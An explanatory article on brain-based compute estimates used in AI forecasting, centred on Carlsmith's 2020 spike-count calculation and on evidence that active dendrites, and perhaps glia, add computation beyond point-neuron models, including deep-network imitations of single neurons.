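# Glial and dendritic computation and the reliability of brain-based compute estimates in AI forecasting

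## How is the brain's computing power turned into a number?

A brain-based compute estimate expresses the human brain's computing power in the units engineers use for computers. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have used such estimates since at least the 1980s. Early forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when computer hardware would match the brain. Later forecasters have asked how much computation it would take to train a system of roughly the brain's power.

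Most of these estimates rest on one short calculation, which counts the electrical pulses that arrive at the connections between nerve cells. It makes little allowance for the possibility that a nerve cell's input branches process signals before passing them on, or that the brain's other cells, the glia, also process information. If either does a lot of processing, the estimates are too low, and forecasts that rely on them may give too early a date for human-level AI.

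*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is probably the most thorough estimate of this kind. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, spoke to more than thirty experts for the study. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do.

### Neurons, synapses and glia

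The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry fast electrical signals, and about 85 billion cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body called the soma, branches called dendrites that receive signals from other cells, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The tip of an axon meets another neuron, usually on a dendrite, at a synapse, where a gap of about 20 nanometres separates the two cells.

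Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell. This difference produces a voltage across the membrane, typically around −70 millivolts at rest. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage. If it rises to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions flow through, and the neuron produces a spike, which is a brief, all-or-nothing pulse that travels down the axon.

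When a spike reaches a synapse, it lets calcium into the tip of the axon, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, though at some synapses most spikes release none. These cross the gap and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron, where ion channels open and shift the voltage slightly. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that shift in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and most accounts of learning in the brain start from those changes.

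Glia make up most of the remaining cells. Biologists long thought of them as maintenance cells, and maintenance is a large part of what they do. The case for a further role is strongest for astrocytes, star-shaped cells whose thin arms wrap around synapses and blood vessels. Astrocytes signal mainly through rises and falls in their internal calcium, which are usually much slower than spikes.

### One unit, three quantities

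Engineers measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Brain estimates are very large, so we write 1e15 for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude. For comparison, a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4e17 FLOP/s.

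FLOP/s measure only arithmetic speed. A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough communication, or its arithmetic units will sit idle. Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate, so his figures do not show that any particular machine could perform the brain's tasks. He also assumes only that enough arithmetic could perform those tasks, so the figures do not imply that neurons themselves do arithmetic on pairs of numbers.

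People who speak of "the brain's FLOP/s" may mean any of three quantities, and these can differ by many orders of magnitude.

Simulation cost is the computation needed to reproduce a biological mechanism at a chosen level of detail. It has no natural upper limit, because one can always choose more detail. Carlsmith cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for emulating a whole brain, which range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural populations to 1e43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

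Sufficient computation is the amount that would let a machine do the tasks the brain does, by whatever method. Carlsmith wants to estimate this quantity, and he uses computer chips to show how far the computation needed to simulate a system can exceed it. A V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might budget one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate its capacity at 2e19 FLOP/s, which is about 200,000 times too high. A brain estimate that counts parts at the wrong level could be too high for the same reason, but it could also be too low if it leaves out a part that matters.

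Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a system, not a rate. It is usually far larger than the compute needed to run the system once. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as much. The two quantities are linked because training a system involves running it many times. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's, based a forecast on that link.

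A discovery about neurons or glia most directly affects estimates of the compute needed to simulate the brain. Suppose a protein network inside a neuron is found to take a million FLOP/s to model faithfully. A few addition operations might still be enough to replace what it contributes to behaviour, and the finding's effect on estimates of training compute would depend on further assumptions about how machines learn.

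### The spike-count sum

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. He judges how much detail is enough by looking at the signals that pass between cells. He reasons that what happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals it sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore or summarise the rest.

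The core of the sum has three terms:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average spikes arriving at each synapse per second × FLOP per arriving spike

| Term | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Product (FLOP/s) | 1e13 | 1e17 |

Researchers estimate the synapse count by multiplying about 100 billion neurons (86 billion, rounded up) by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The count is uncertain because synapses are visible only with an electron microscope, and those in human tissue start to decay soon after death.

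The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest account of a synapse, in which an arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight. This takes one addition and no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or does not. The addition need not be very precise either. Estimates of how many distinct strengths a synapse can have vary, but they correspond to only a few bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

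The high figure of 100 covers the 40 FLOP that Rahul Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 estimate, assigned to the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. It also leaves a margin for other complications missed by treating that effect as a single addition. Synapses are also unreliable, but Carlsmith doubts that this adds much to the estimate, since a computer can imitate simple randomness with few operations.

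The estimate depends heavily on counting FLOPs only when a spike reaches a synapse, a choice that Carlsmith acknowledges "is doing a lot of work". Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that requires 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

The full budget has two more entries. One is for firing decisions, the step at which a neuron turns its inputs into spikes or silence. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might look negligible. But modellers usually recompute a neuron's state many times a second whether or not it fires, and the two differences roughly cancel. Carlsmith works through several models of increasing detail:

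- A rule common in artificial neural networks, which turns any negative input into zero and passes a positive one through unchanged, costs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron if applied every 10 milliseconds, and 1e13 for the brain.
- A compact model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 1e15 for the brain.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 for the brain.

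His high-end estimate is 1e17, which he thinks is more than is needed. The versions of these whose compute he estimates are all point neurons, which treat the cell as a single spot with one voltage and no branches.

The other entry is for learning. Simple rules for changing synaptic weights take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and the method engineers use to train artificial networks roughly doubles the compute needed to run them. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike but calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Some of the changes involved are slow and rare, so they would take little compute, but there is no agreed model of how the brain learns.

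Three entries of the same size would strictly add up to a range of 3e13 to 3e17, but Carlsmith leaves it at 1e13 to 1e17 because he thinks the extra precision would mislead. He also admits that he did not work out the entries independently, but started from one FLOP per spike and asked what two further orders of magnitude would cover. The range is therefore a judgement about which models are plausible, and its ends are not the limits of a measured error.

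### Energy and the firing rate

The average firing rate, the middle term in the calculation, accounts for much of the spread among older estimates. Many were based on 10 spikes a second, and some on 100 or more. Neurons can fire that fast in bursts, but recordings in living animals usually give averages between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in the cat's visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings could miss them.

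Energy use provides a check on estimates of firing rates that does not depend on where electrodes are placed. Each spike lets ions leak across the cell's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. Dividing the energy that the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) has available for this pumping by the energy needed for one spike gives the average rate. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) summarises such a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, which gives about 0.16 spikes a second.

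The estimated firing rate does not seem very sensitive to the inputs. Carlsmith reports that it rose only to 0.94 spikes a second when Lennie chose values that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 a second would take more than the whole body does. Carlsmith therefore settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

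Lennie's calculation covers the cortex, but about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps control movement. Leaving out the cerebellum probably lowers the count of spikes at synapses by less than its number of neurons suggests, because most of those neurons have comparatively few synapses and the cerebellum uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy.

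If we keep Carlsmith's other figures but use the older firing rate of 100 spikes a second, the range becomes 1e16 to 1e19 FLOP/s. Changing this one disputed input can move the estimate by two or three orders of magnitude, even before accounting for dendrites or glia.

### Enough, required and equivalent

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance with the right software, and he sees a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. Both probabilities express his personal confidence. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people inclined to low numbers.

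Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between how much computing power is enough and how much is required. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and the only existing bridge like it contains 100,000 bricks. That many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer, and you can't find out how many fewer by counting the bricks in the existing bridge. If the existing bridge is steel instead, you can still try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job. But asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no clear answer unless you specify what you want to know. Carlsmith avoids calling any FLOP/s figure the brain's equivalent for the same reason.

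The distinction determines how a new finding in neuroscience affects the estimate. If a mechanism missing from the spike count turns out to matter, the case that 1e15 is enough gets weaker, because a model without the mechanism might fail at some of the brain's tasks. But the finding wouldn't show that more than 1e15 is required, since a machine might do those tasks by a method that evolution never found and that uses less compute. Showing that more is required would mean ruling out every such method, which anatomy alone cannot do.

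One argument for bringing the two claims closer together comes from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. He expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's resources. If he is right, we can learn a good deal about the minimum from the resources the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

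### Other ways to get a number

Carlsmith compares the spike count with three other methods, each of which can catch a different kind of mistake.

One method starts with a brain region whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up the computing power needed for that job according to the region's share of the brain. This could show that an estimate based on counting spikes is much too low, even if nobody knows which mechanism the estimate left out. But the results range from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s, so the check is weak.

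The energy-limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. With a power supply of roughly 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. If one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does for each bit it erases, which is plausible but unproven, then any estimate above about 7e21 FLOP per second is too high.

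The communication method estimates the brain's computing power by comparing how fast information moves around the brain and around computers, assuming that both have a similar balance between moving data and computing with it. It can test whether a very high estimate is plausible given how slowly signals travel in the brain. One rough comparison suggests 1e14 FLOP/s or less and another suggests 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not vet either.

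### What the sum takes for granted

None of these checks is precise enough to replace the spike count, so the assumptions behind that count matter. In his shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith makes two claims. The first is that ordinary signalling between neurons, together with learning, can be captured with 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The second is that this is most of the computation needed, because the brain's other signals, however important they may be, would not take a comparable amount to capture.

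These claims assume that modeling events inside a neuron, above all in its dendrites, takes little more compute than a simple model of firing, and that signals from glia add little to the total. Carlsmith holds this assumption tentatively. He calls dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about the compute needed for firing decisions, and his confidence about glia and certain other signals is based mainly on his impression that computational neuroscientists regard them as secondary.

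Estimates depend heavily on the starting point. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted start with simple models that have had some success and want strong evidence before adding anything, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want strong evidence before leaving anything out. A complete working model of even a small nervous system would help show which approach is better. Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions, and he did not think a shortage of FLOP/s was the main reason.

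## What can active dendrites do that a simple summing neuron cannot?

The point neurons in Carlsmith's budget add up their inputs and apply one rule to the total. If x₁ to xₙ are the inputs and w₁ to wₙ are the synaptic weights, then

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where g might be a threshold that gives 1 (a spike) when the total is high enough and 0 otherwise. Because g acts only on the total, it makes no difference which synapses supplied it. Twenty weak inputs scattered over the cell have the same effect as twenty equally weak inputs side by side.

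Dendrites have ion channels that respond to voltage, so they can amplify a signal or produce a local spike before anything reaches the soma. The effect of one synapse may then depend on the activity of neighbouring synapses. Most of the evidence comes from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex and of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. A pyramidal neuron has short basal dendrites around its soma and a long apical dendrite, which in the cortex rises towards the brain's surface and ends in a cluster of thin branches called the tuft.

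### Signals fade on the way to the soma

A dendrite without active channels behaves like a leaky cable. Current escapes through the membrane as it flows, and the membrane stores charge, so a sharp voltage change near the tip reaches the soma smaller, later and more spread out. The length constant is the distance over which a steady voltage falls to about 37% of its starting value. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reported a length constant of 195 micrometres for signals travelling to the soma. At that rate, a steady signal from 600 micrometres away arrives at about 5% of its original size, and brief signals shrink even more.

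*Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a modelling study of the same kind of cell, reports a similar result for single synapses. An input that raises the voltage by 12.7 millivolts at the synapse raises it by only 0.3 millivolts at the soma. In these models, about 134 synapses had to be active at once to give the cell a 50% chance of firing.

This loss does not by itself rule out a point neuron, since a modeller can give distant synapses smaller weights. But passive branches do depart from simple addition when active synapses are close together. Current flows into a synapse because of the voltage difference across the membrane, and each active synapse reduces that difference for its neighbours, so their combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) reports this shortfall in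 every simulated arrangement that used only the fastest common type of excitatory receptor.

### Neighbouring synapses can reinforce one another

That fast type is the AMPA receptor, which opens when the neurotransmitter glutamate binds to it and closes within a few milliseconds. Many of the same synapses have NMDA receptors, which also need glutamate to open. At resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the NMDA receptor's channel, and only a rise in the local voltage drives it out. In the equation that Li and colleagues use, an NMDA receptor conducts at about 1% of its unblocked level at −75 millivolts, 14% at −40 and 43% at −20.

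This creates positive feedback, because current through the NMDA receptors raises the voltage, which unplugs more receptors and lets in more current. One active synapse rarely starts the process. But if glutamate reaches several synapses close together on a thin branch within a few tens of milliseconds, the voltage there can jump. This jump, called an NMDA spike, typically lasts tens of milliseconds because NMDA receptors close slowly, and it stays mostly within its branch. The soma receives a broad bump in voltage, larger than the sum of the synapses' separate effects.

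When experimenters stimulated two nearby sites on one thin dendritic branch in slices of rat cortex, the combined response followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. When the sites were far apart or on different branches, the responses simply added.

Human neurons seem to produce NMDA spikes less readily than rodent neurons. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022), in *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation*, found that human cells need more input to produce them. Based on their models, they attribute this to the greater width of human dendrites, in which the same current raises the voltage less.

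Timing matters as well as position. When Li and colleagues activated synapses with both receptor types at the same instant, the combined response was mostly smaller than the sum of the individual responses, but it was well above that sum when they spread the activity over time. This was true whether the synapses were close together or far apart, so clustering may matter less than the rat experiments suggest.

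### A neuron as a two-layer network

If each thin branch applies its own S-shaped rule, the neuron resembles a small artificial neural network with two layers:

branch output: bⱼ = s(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

cell output: y = g(Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the i-th input to branch j, s is the branch's rule, aⱼ is how strongly branch j influences the soma, and g is the soma's rule. If s were a straight line through zero, the two steps would reduce to the single sum of a point neuron.

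Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) tested the idea in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, using a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus. They activated dozens of synapses in various arrangements across the cell's apical dendrites and tried to predict its firing rate. A two-layer formula that treated each of the several dozen thin end branches as a separate subunit explained 94% of the variance in firing rate, compared with 82% for a single-layer formula.

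Simple summing therefore predicted most of the variation, and the branches accounted for two-thirds of the rest. Both percentages depend on the arrangements of synapses that Poirazi and her coauthors chose. They also describe the average firing rate of a simulated cell, which is easier to predict than the timing of its spikes. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* (2019) extends the two-layer description to models of basket cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. Some of these cells' branches amplify combined inputs, while others dampen them.

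An example with invented numbers shows what the extra layer can do. Suppose a neuron has four branches with four synapses each, and each active synapse raises its branch's voltage by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the branch rule, we can borrow the stand-in for an NMDA spike used by Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*. The branch passes on a voltage V unchanged up to a threshold b. Above the threshold, it passes on

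b + (1 − b) × tanh(m(V − b)/(1 − b))

where m sets the steepness and tanh is a function that rises and then levels off at 1. Let b be 0.2 and m be 5, and let the soma fire when the branch outputs add up to at least 0.6.

| Four active synapses | Voltage in each active branch | Output of each active branch | Total at soma | Does the cell fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one branch | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Yes |
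| One on each branch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |

A point neuron would get a total of 0.4 in both cases, and no choice of weights would let it separate every clustered pattern from every spread one. The 16 synapses can be divided into four clustered patterns, one for each branch. They can also be divided into four spread patterns, with the first synapse on every branch in one pattern, the second on every branch in another, and so on. Each division uses every synapse exactly once, so the four clustered totals and the four spread totals have the same sum. If every clustered pattern reaches the threshold, at least one spread pattern must reach it too.

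A neuron with branches of this kind can respond to inputs that tend to occur together. Jones and colleagues trained model neurons to sort signals into four classes that differed only in which of 200 input channels rose and fell together, a task that single-layer networks cannot solve. The models performed well when they had nonlinear branches and could move their synapses, and related inputs ended up clustered on the same branches. Shuffling the connections after training reduced performance, but it disrupted more than the clusters, so the result does not show that clustering was necessary.

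### When both ends of the cell are active

The tuft of a pyramidal neuron in layer 5 of the cortex can be most of a millimetre from the soma, so its inputs weaken greatly before they reach the soma. These cells have a second site where large spikes can start, high on the apical dendrite. Strong input to the tuft opens voltage-sensitive calcium channels there and produces a calcium spike, which can send enough current to the soma to make the axon fire a burst of spikes. Calcium spikes usually last longer than axonal spikes, though their duration varies a lot. Magó, Kis and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct dendritic Ca2+ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations*, compared two types of pyramidal cell in the rat hippocampus after blocking their sodium channels. Calcium spikes averaged about 39 milliseconds in one type. The other type had slow spikes of about 167 milliseconds and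 fast ones of about 9 milliseconds.

Spikes that start in the axon can also strengthen the effect of tuft input, because they travel back up the dendrites as well as out to other cells. Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999) studied this in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, using slices of rat cortex and up to three electrodes on a single cell. In one cell, they injected a small current, shaped like a synaptic signal, high on the dendrite, which raised the voltage at the soma by only 1.4 millivolts. A spike started at the soma reached the tuft but produced no calcium spike alone. When they combined the two, 5 milliseconds apart, the cell produced a calcium spike and a burst of axonal spikes.

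The effect appeared in all 27 cells tested. On average, a returning spike halved the dendritic current needed for a calcium spike, and the resulting bursts contained two or three spikes at about 100 a second. Dendritic input worked best 3 to 7 milliseconds after the spike at the soma. From 10 to 130 milliseconds after that spike, a calcium spike was slightly harder to trigger than with no earlier spike. One spike from a single inhibitory neuron was enough to abolish the calcium spike and the burst while leaving the first axonal spike intact.

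A point neuron also fires more when it gets more input, but extra input near the soma would work as well as input to the tuft. Some of these cells, however, did not burst even during prolonged current at the soma, but did burst when a single spike coincided with input to the upper dendrite.

It is less certain how often this happens under natural conditions. When Larkum and colleagues stimulated nerve fibres instead of injecting current, only three of ten cells produced a full calcium spike until the experimenters partly blocked inhibition. Some layer 5 cells also lack the mechanism. *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* (2020) describes cells of one type that had the mechanism in one visual area of the mouse cortex but not in another.

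### Dendritic spikes that weaken as input grows

Gidon and colleagues found dendritic spikes that get weaker with more input, unlike those described so far, which get stronger or at least no weaker. They recorded from the somas and dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. Injecting current into the upper dendrites often produced calcium spikes about 4 milliseconds wide. These were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them. According to the curve fitted to the recordings, doubling that current reduced them to less than a tenth of their full height.

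These spikes triggered spikes at the soma in 17 of 37 cells and stayed in the dendrite in the other 20. One cell fired when the dendritic current was 260 or 275 picoamperes, but not when it was weaker or stronger.

A dendrite with this property could compute exclusive-or (XOR), a logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. Suppose that either of two groups of synapses, X or Y, can bring the dendrite just to its threshold:

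| X | Y | Drive to the dendrite | Dendritic spike | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | None | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Just enough | Large | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Just enough | Large | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Far above threshold | Weak | 0 |

A single point neuron with a threshold cannot fire for X alone and for Y alone without also firing for both together. Its threshold must be above zero, or it would fire with no input. If X and Y each reach that threshold alone, their sum must exceed it.

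Gidon and colleagues demonstrated exclusive-or in a computer model based on their recordings, using two groups of 25 excitatory synapses. Activating both groups weakened the dendritic spike, and adding inhibition restored it, so inhibition in effect made the dendrite more excitable. They did not show a living cell performing exclusive-or on signals from other neurons.

Magó and colleagues later found similar spikes in the rat hippocampus. These were wider and smaller than the human spikes, but stronger current shrank them at nearly the same rate. In 6 of 12 dendrites, stronger current also made the spikes less likely to fire the cell. The phenomenon is therefore not unique to humans and is unlikely to be a product of disease.

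Gooch and colleagues (2022), in *High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons*, recorded from the same layers in humans and rats and got a different result. Dendrites in both species produced spikes across a wide range of input strengths, and these spikes depended on sodium channels, as familiar dendritic spikes often do. The two kinds of spike may occur in different cells or different parts of a dendrite, but nobody has established which is typical. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, point out that results are hard to compare between laboratories because human samples are rare and vary in disease, brain area, drug history and the patient's age.

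Li and colleagues used simulations to test whether exclusive-or would still work with realistic, irregular input. It worked in at least 18 of 20 runs when synapses were active at random times, but failed when they were all active at once, because a brief input couldn't keep the voltage high enough for long enough. Their model uses the equations that Gidon's team wrote for the weakening spike, so the results depend on those equations being right and are not independent evidence for them.

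### Active channels that straighten the sum

Fişek and Häusser note that dendritic specialisations such as active channels can make the relation between a neuron's input and output simple and linear, as well as complex.

In passive dendrites, distant synapses lose most of their signal and neighbouring synapses weaken one another's effect, so inputs do not add linearly. The argument for linearity is that channels that add a little current as the voltage rises counteract both distortions. If the boost were about the right size, ten active synapses would have about ten times the effect of one, wherever they sat, and the cell would behave much like a point neuron. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, suggests that dendritic spikes may compensate in this way for the strong fading of signals in human layer 2/3 cells.

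In simulations by Li and colleagues, the combined response with AMPA receptors alone was smaller than simple addition would give. With NMDA receptors alone, the response jumped sharply above that level, and with a mixture of the two it rose above it more gradually. NMDA receptors could therefore bring the response closer to simple addition if they boost it moderately, or turn the branch into a separate unit with its own threshold if they boost it more strongly.

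If the boost mostly makes summation more linear, the spike-count estimate can ignore it with little loss of accuracy, however much computation it would take to simulate the channels. But if inputs are often strong enough to set off local spikes, a single sum per neuron is too simple a model. Finding out which is more common requires recordings in living animals, because cutting a brain slice severs most of the connections that supply a neuron's natural input.

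Even strongly nonlinear dendrites may do nothing that a network of point neurons can't. Three point neurons are enough for exclusive-or, though imitating a whole neuron in detail may take many more. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing a neuron to a multilayer network shows that dendrites are useful, but not that they are necessary. They think dendrites' special contribution is to learning. In one type of model they review, a synapse on a dendrite compares the local voltage with the soma's activity and changes its weight to reduce the difference, so the neuron can correct its errors using signals it already has. If they are right, part of the compute needed to model dendrites should be counted under learning rather than firing decisions in Carlsmith's budget.

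## How large a network does it take to imitate one neuron?

Researchers can gauge how much dendrites add to a point neuron by training an artificial neural network to imitate a single cell. They send the same input spikes to the cell and the network, then adjust the network until it predicts the cell's output. If one unit is enough, the cell is little more than a point neuron, but if only a large network can make the prediction, the dendrites may be performing computation that the spike-count estimate leaves out.

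*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020; later version in *Neuron*, 2021) is the best-known attempt to imitate one neuron with an artificial network. Running a network as large as theirs for every neuron in the brain would take about 2e21 FLOP/s, two million times the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. In 2023, a different kind of network imitated the same cell with about a thousandth of the compute.

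### Seven layers for one simulated cell

Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a simulated neuron, because nobody can yet record all the inputs that reach a living neuron's dendrites. The simulation was a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the rat cortex. It divides the dendrites into several hundred short segments, includes 12 kinds of ion channel and can produce calcium spikes. Each segment has one excitatory synapse, with both AMPA and NMDA receptors, and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 synapses. The synapses received random spikes at rates that varied during each run.

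For each millisecond, the network had to predict the voltage at the soma and whether the cell fired. Beniaguev and colleagues first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit could imitate it, so the method does produce a small network when the cell is simple.

The layer 5 cell was much harder to imitate. Beniaguev and colleagues tried many fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, but none fitted well. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network that had seven layers of 128 units, or channels, each. Its units apply the same weights to a sliding window of recent activity.

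They scored its spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher chance of firing to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. It also explained 94.6% of the variance in the soma's voltage.

An AUC of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because spikes are rare. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for each spike. If a network wrongly predicted a spike in just 0.2% of those, it would predict about two false spikes for every real one, though some of the false ones might be only a few milliseconds from a real spike.

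Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors, which make neighbouring synapses reinforce one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9913. That network gave almost no weight to synapses on the tuft, even though the cell still produced occasional calcium spikes. A single hidden unit wasn't enough, so the cell's other mechanisms must account for some of the complexity.

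A single branch was easy to imitate, even with NMDA receptors. A network with four hidden units was enough for a nine-synapse branch of a mouse layer 2/3 cell. It also predicted how the voltage at the soma would change when the synapses fired in different orders, with a correlation of 0.99. The need for a deep network therefore seems to come from combining many such branches.

### What the network costs to run

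Carlsmith worked out the network's running cost and checked the figure with Beniaguev. Each weight in the network multiplies an input and adds the result to a total, which takes two FLOP. With windows of 35 milliseconds, the number of these multiply-adds per millisecond is:

- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 units ≈ 5.7 million
- Six later layers: 6 × 128 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 units ≈ 3.4 million

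Imitating one neuron takes about 1e7 multiply-adds per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 1e11 neurons gives 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Popular accounts usually describe the size of the network by its number of units. The researchers' institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences (ELSC), says in *In the Spotlight* that simulating one cortical neuron takes about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, rounded this to 1,000 and inferred that people probably underestimate animal brains relative to artificial networks. But the number of units is a poor measure of compute. The seven-layer network has only 896 hidden units, but each unit in its first layer has about 45,000 connections, and the network uses all of them every millisecond.

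The whole-brain figure also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Leaving out the cerebellum's many neurons, most of which have few synapses, would reduce the total to about 4e20. Carlsmith notes that the figure could also be too low, because a faithful imitation might need finer time steps, greater accuracy or a more detailed model of the cell, and because the sum includes nothing for learning.

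Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation, but a rough calculation shows that this doesn't mean it did less arithmetic. The simulation has 639 dendritic segments, if we count one for each pair of synapses. If each segment requires as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, about 1.2e6 FLOP/s, the whole cell requires about 8e8 FLOP/s. The extra kinds of ion channel and shorter time steps might raise this to around 1e10 FLOP/s.

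By this estimate, the simulation needs about as much arithmetic as the network, or less. The difference in speed probably comes from how well graphics chips run large neural networks. Replacing the biology with networks might therefore save no arithmetic, and a direct simulation of the same cells might need no more than the 2e21 figure.

### The same cell with a few thousand parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that a convolutional network was the wrong tool. It has no lasting memory, so it must keep going back over a window of past activity. A neuron's past is already present in its current state, for example in its voltage and its calcium level. Their model, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, also has an internal state, which it updates every millisecond:

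1. Each synapse has a trace that jumps when a spike arrives and then fades over about 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with one hidden layer reads the traces and the current values of a set of memory units, and proposes a change to each memory unit.
3. Each memory unit keeps part of its old value and adds part of the proposed change.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

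The rule for the third step is

new value = κ × old value + λ(1 − κ) × proposed change

where κ is exp(−1/τ), τ is the unit's memory time in milliseconds, and λ sets how large the changes can be. Training adjusts τ, so different units can remember for different lengths of time.

An ELM neuron with 20 memory units and about 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) reached an AUC of 0.991 on the data that Beniaguev and colleagues released. The convolutional network needs about 10 million parameters. An LSTM, a standard network that also has a memory, needs 266,000, so memory alone accounts for much of the reduction in parameters.

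A second version first adds up the synaptic inputs on each of 45 branches and passes only the totals to the small network. It reached the same standard with 8,104 parameters, and a smaller version with 15 memory units and 5,329 parameters scored 0.9915. Fits got worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored which synapses were neighbours, so the model depends on the layout of the dendrites. But within a branch, plain addition was enough. Giving each branch its own nonlinear rule made the fit slightly worse, perhaps because the small network already supplies the nonlinearity.

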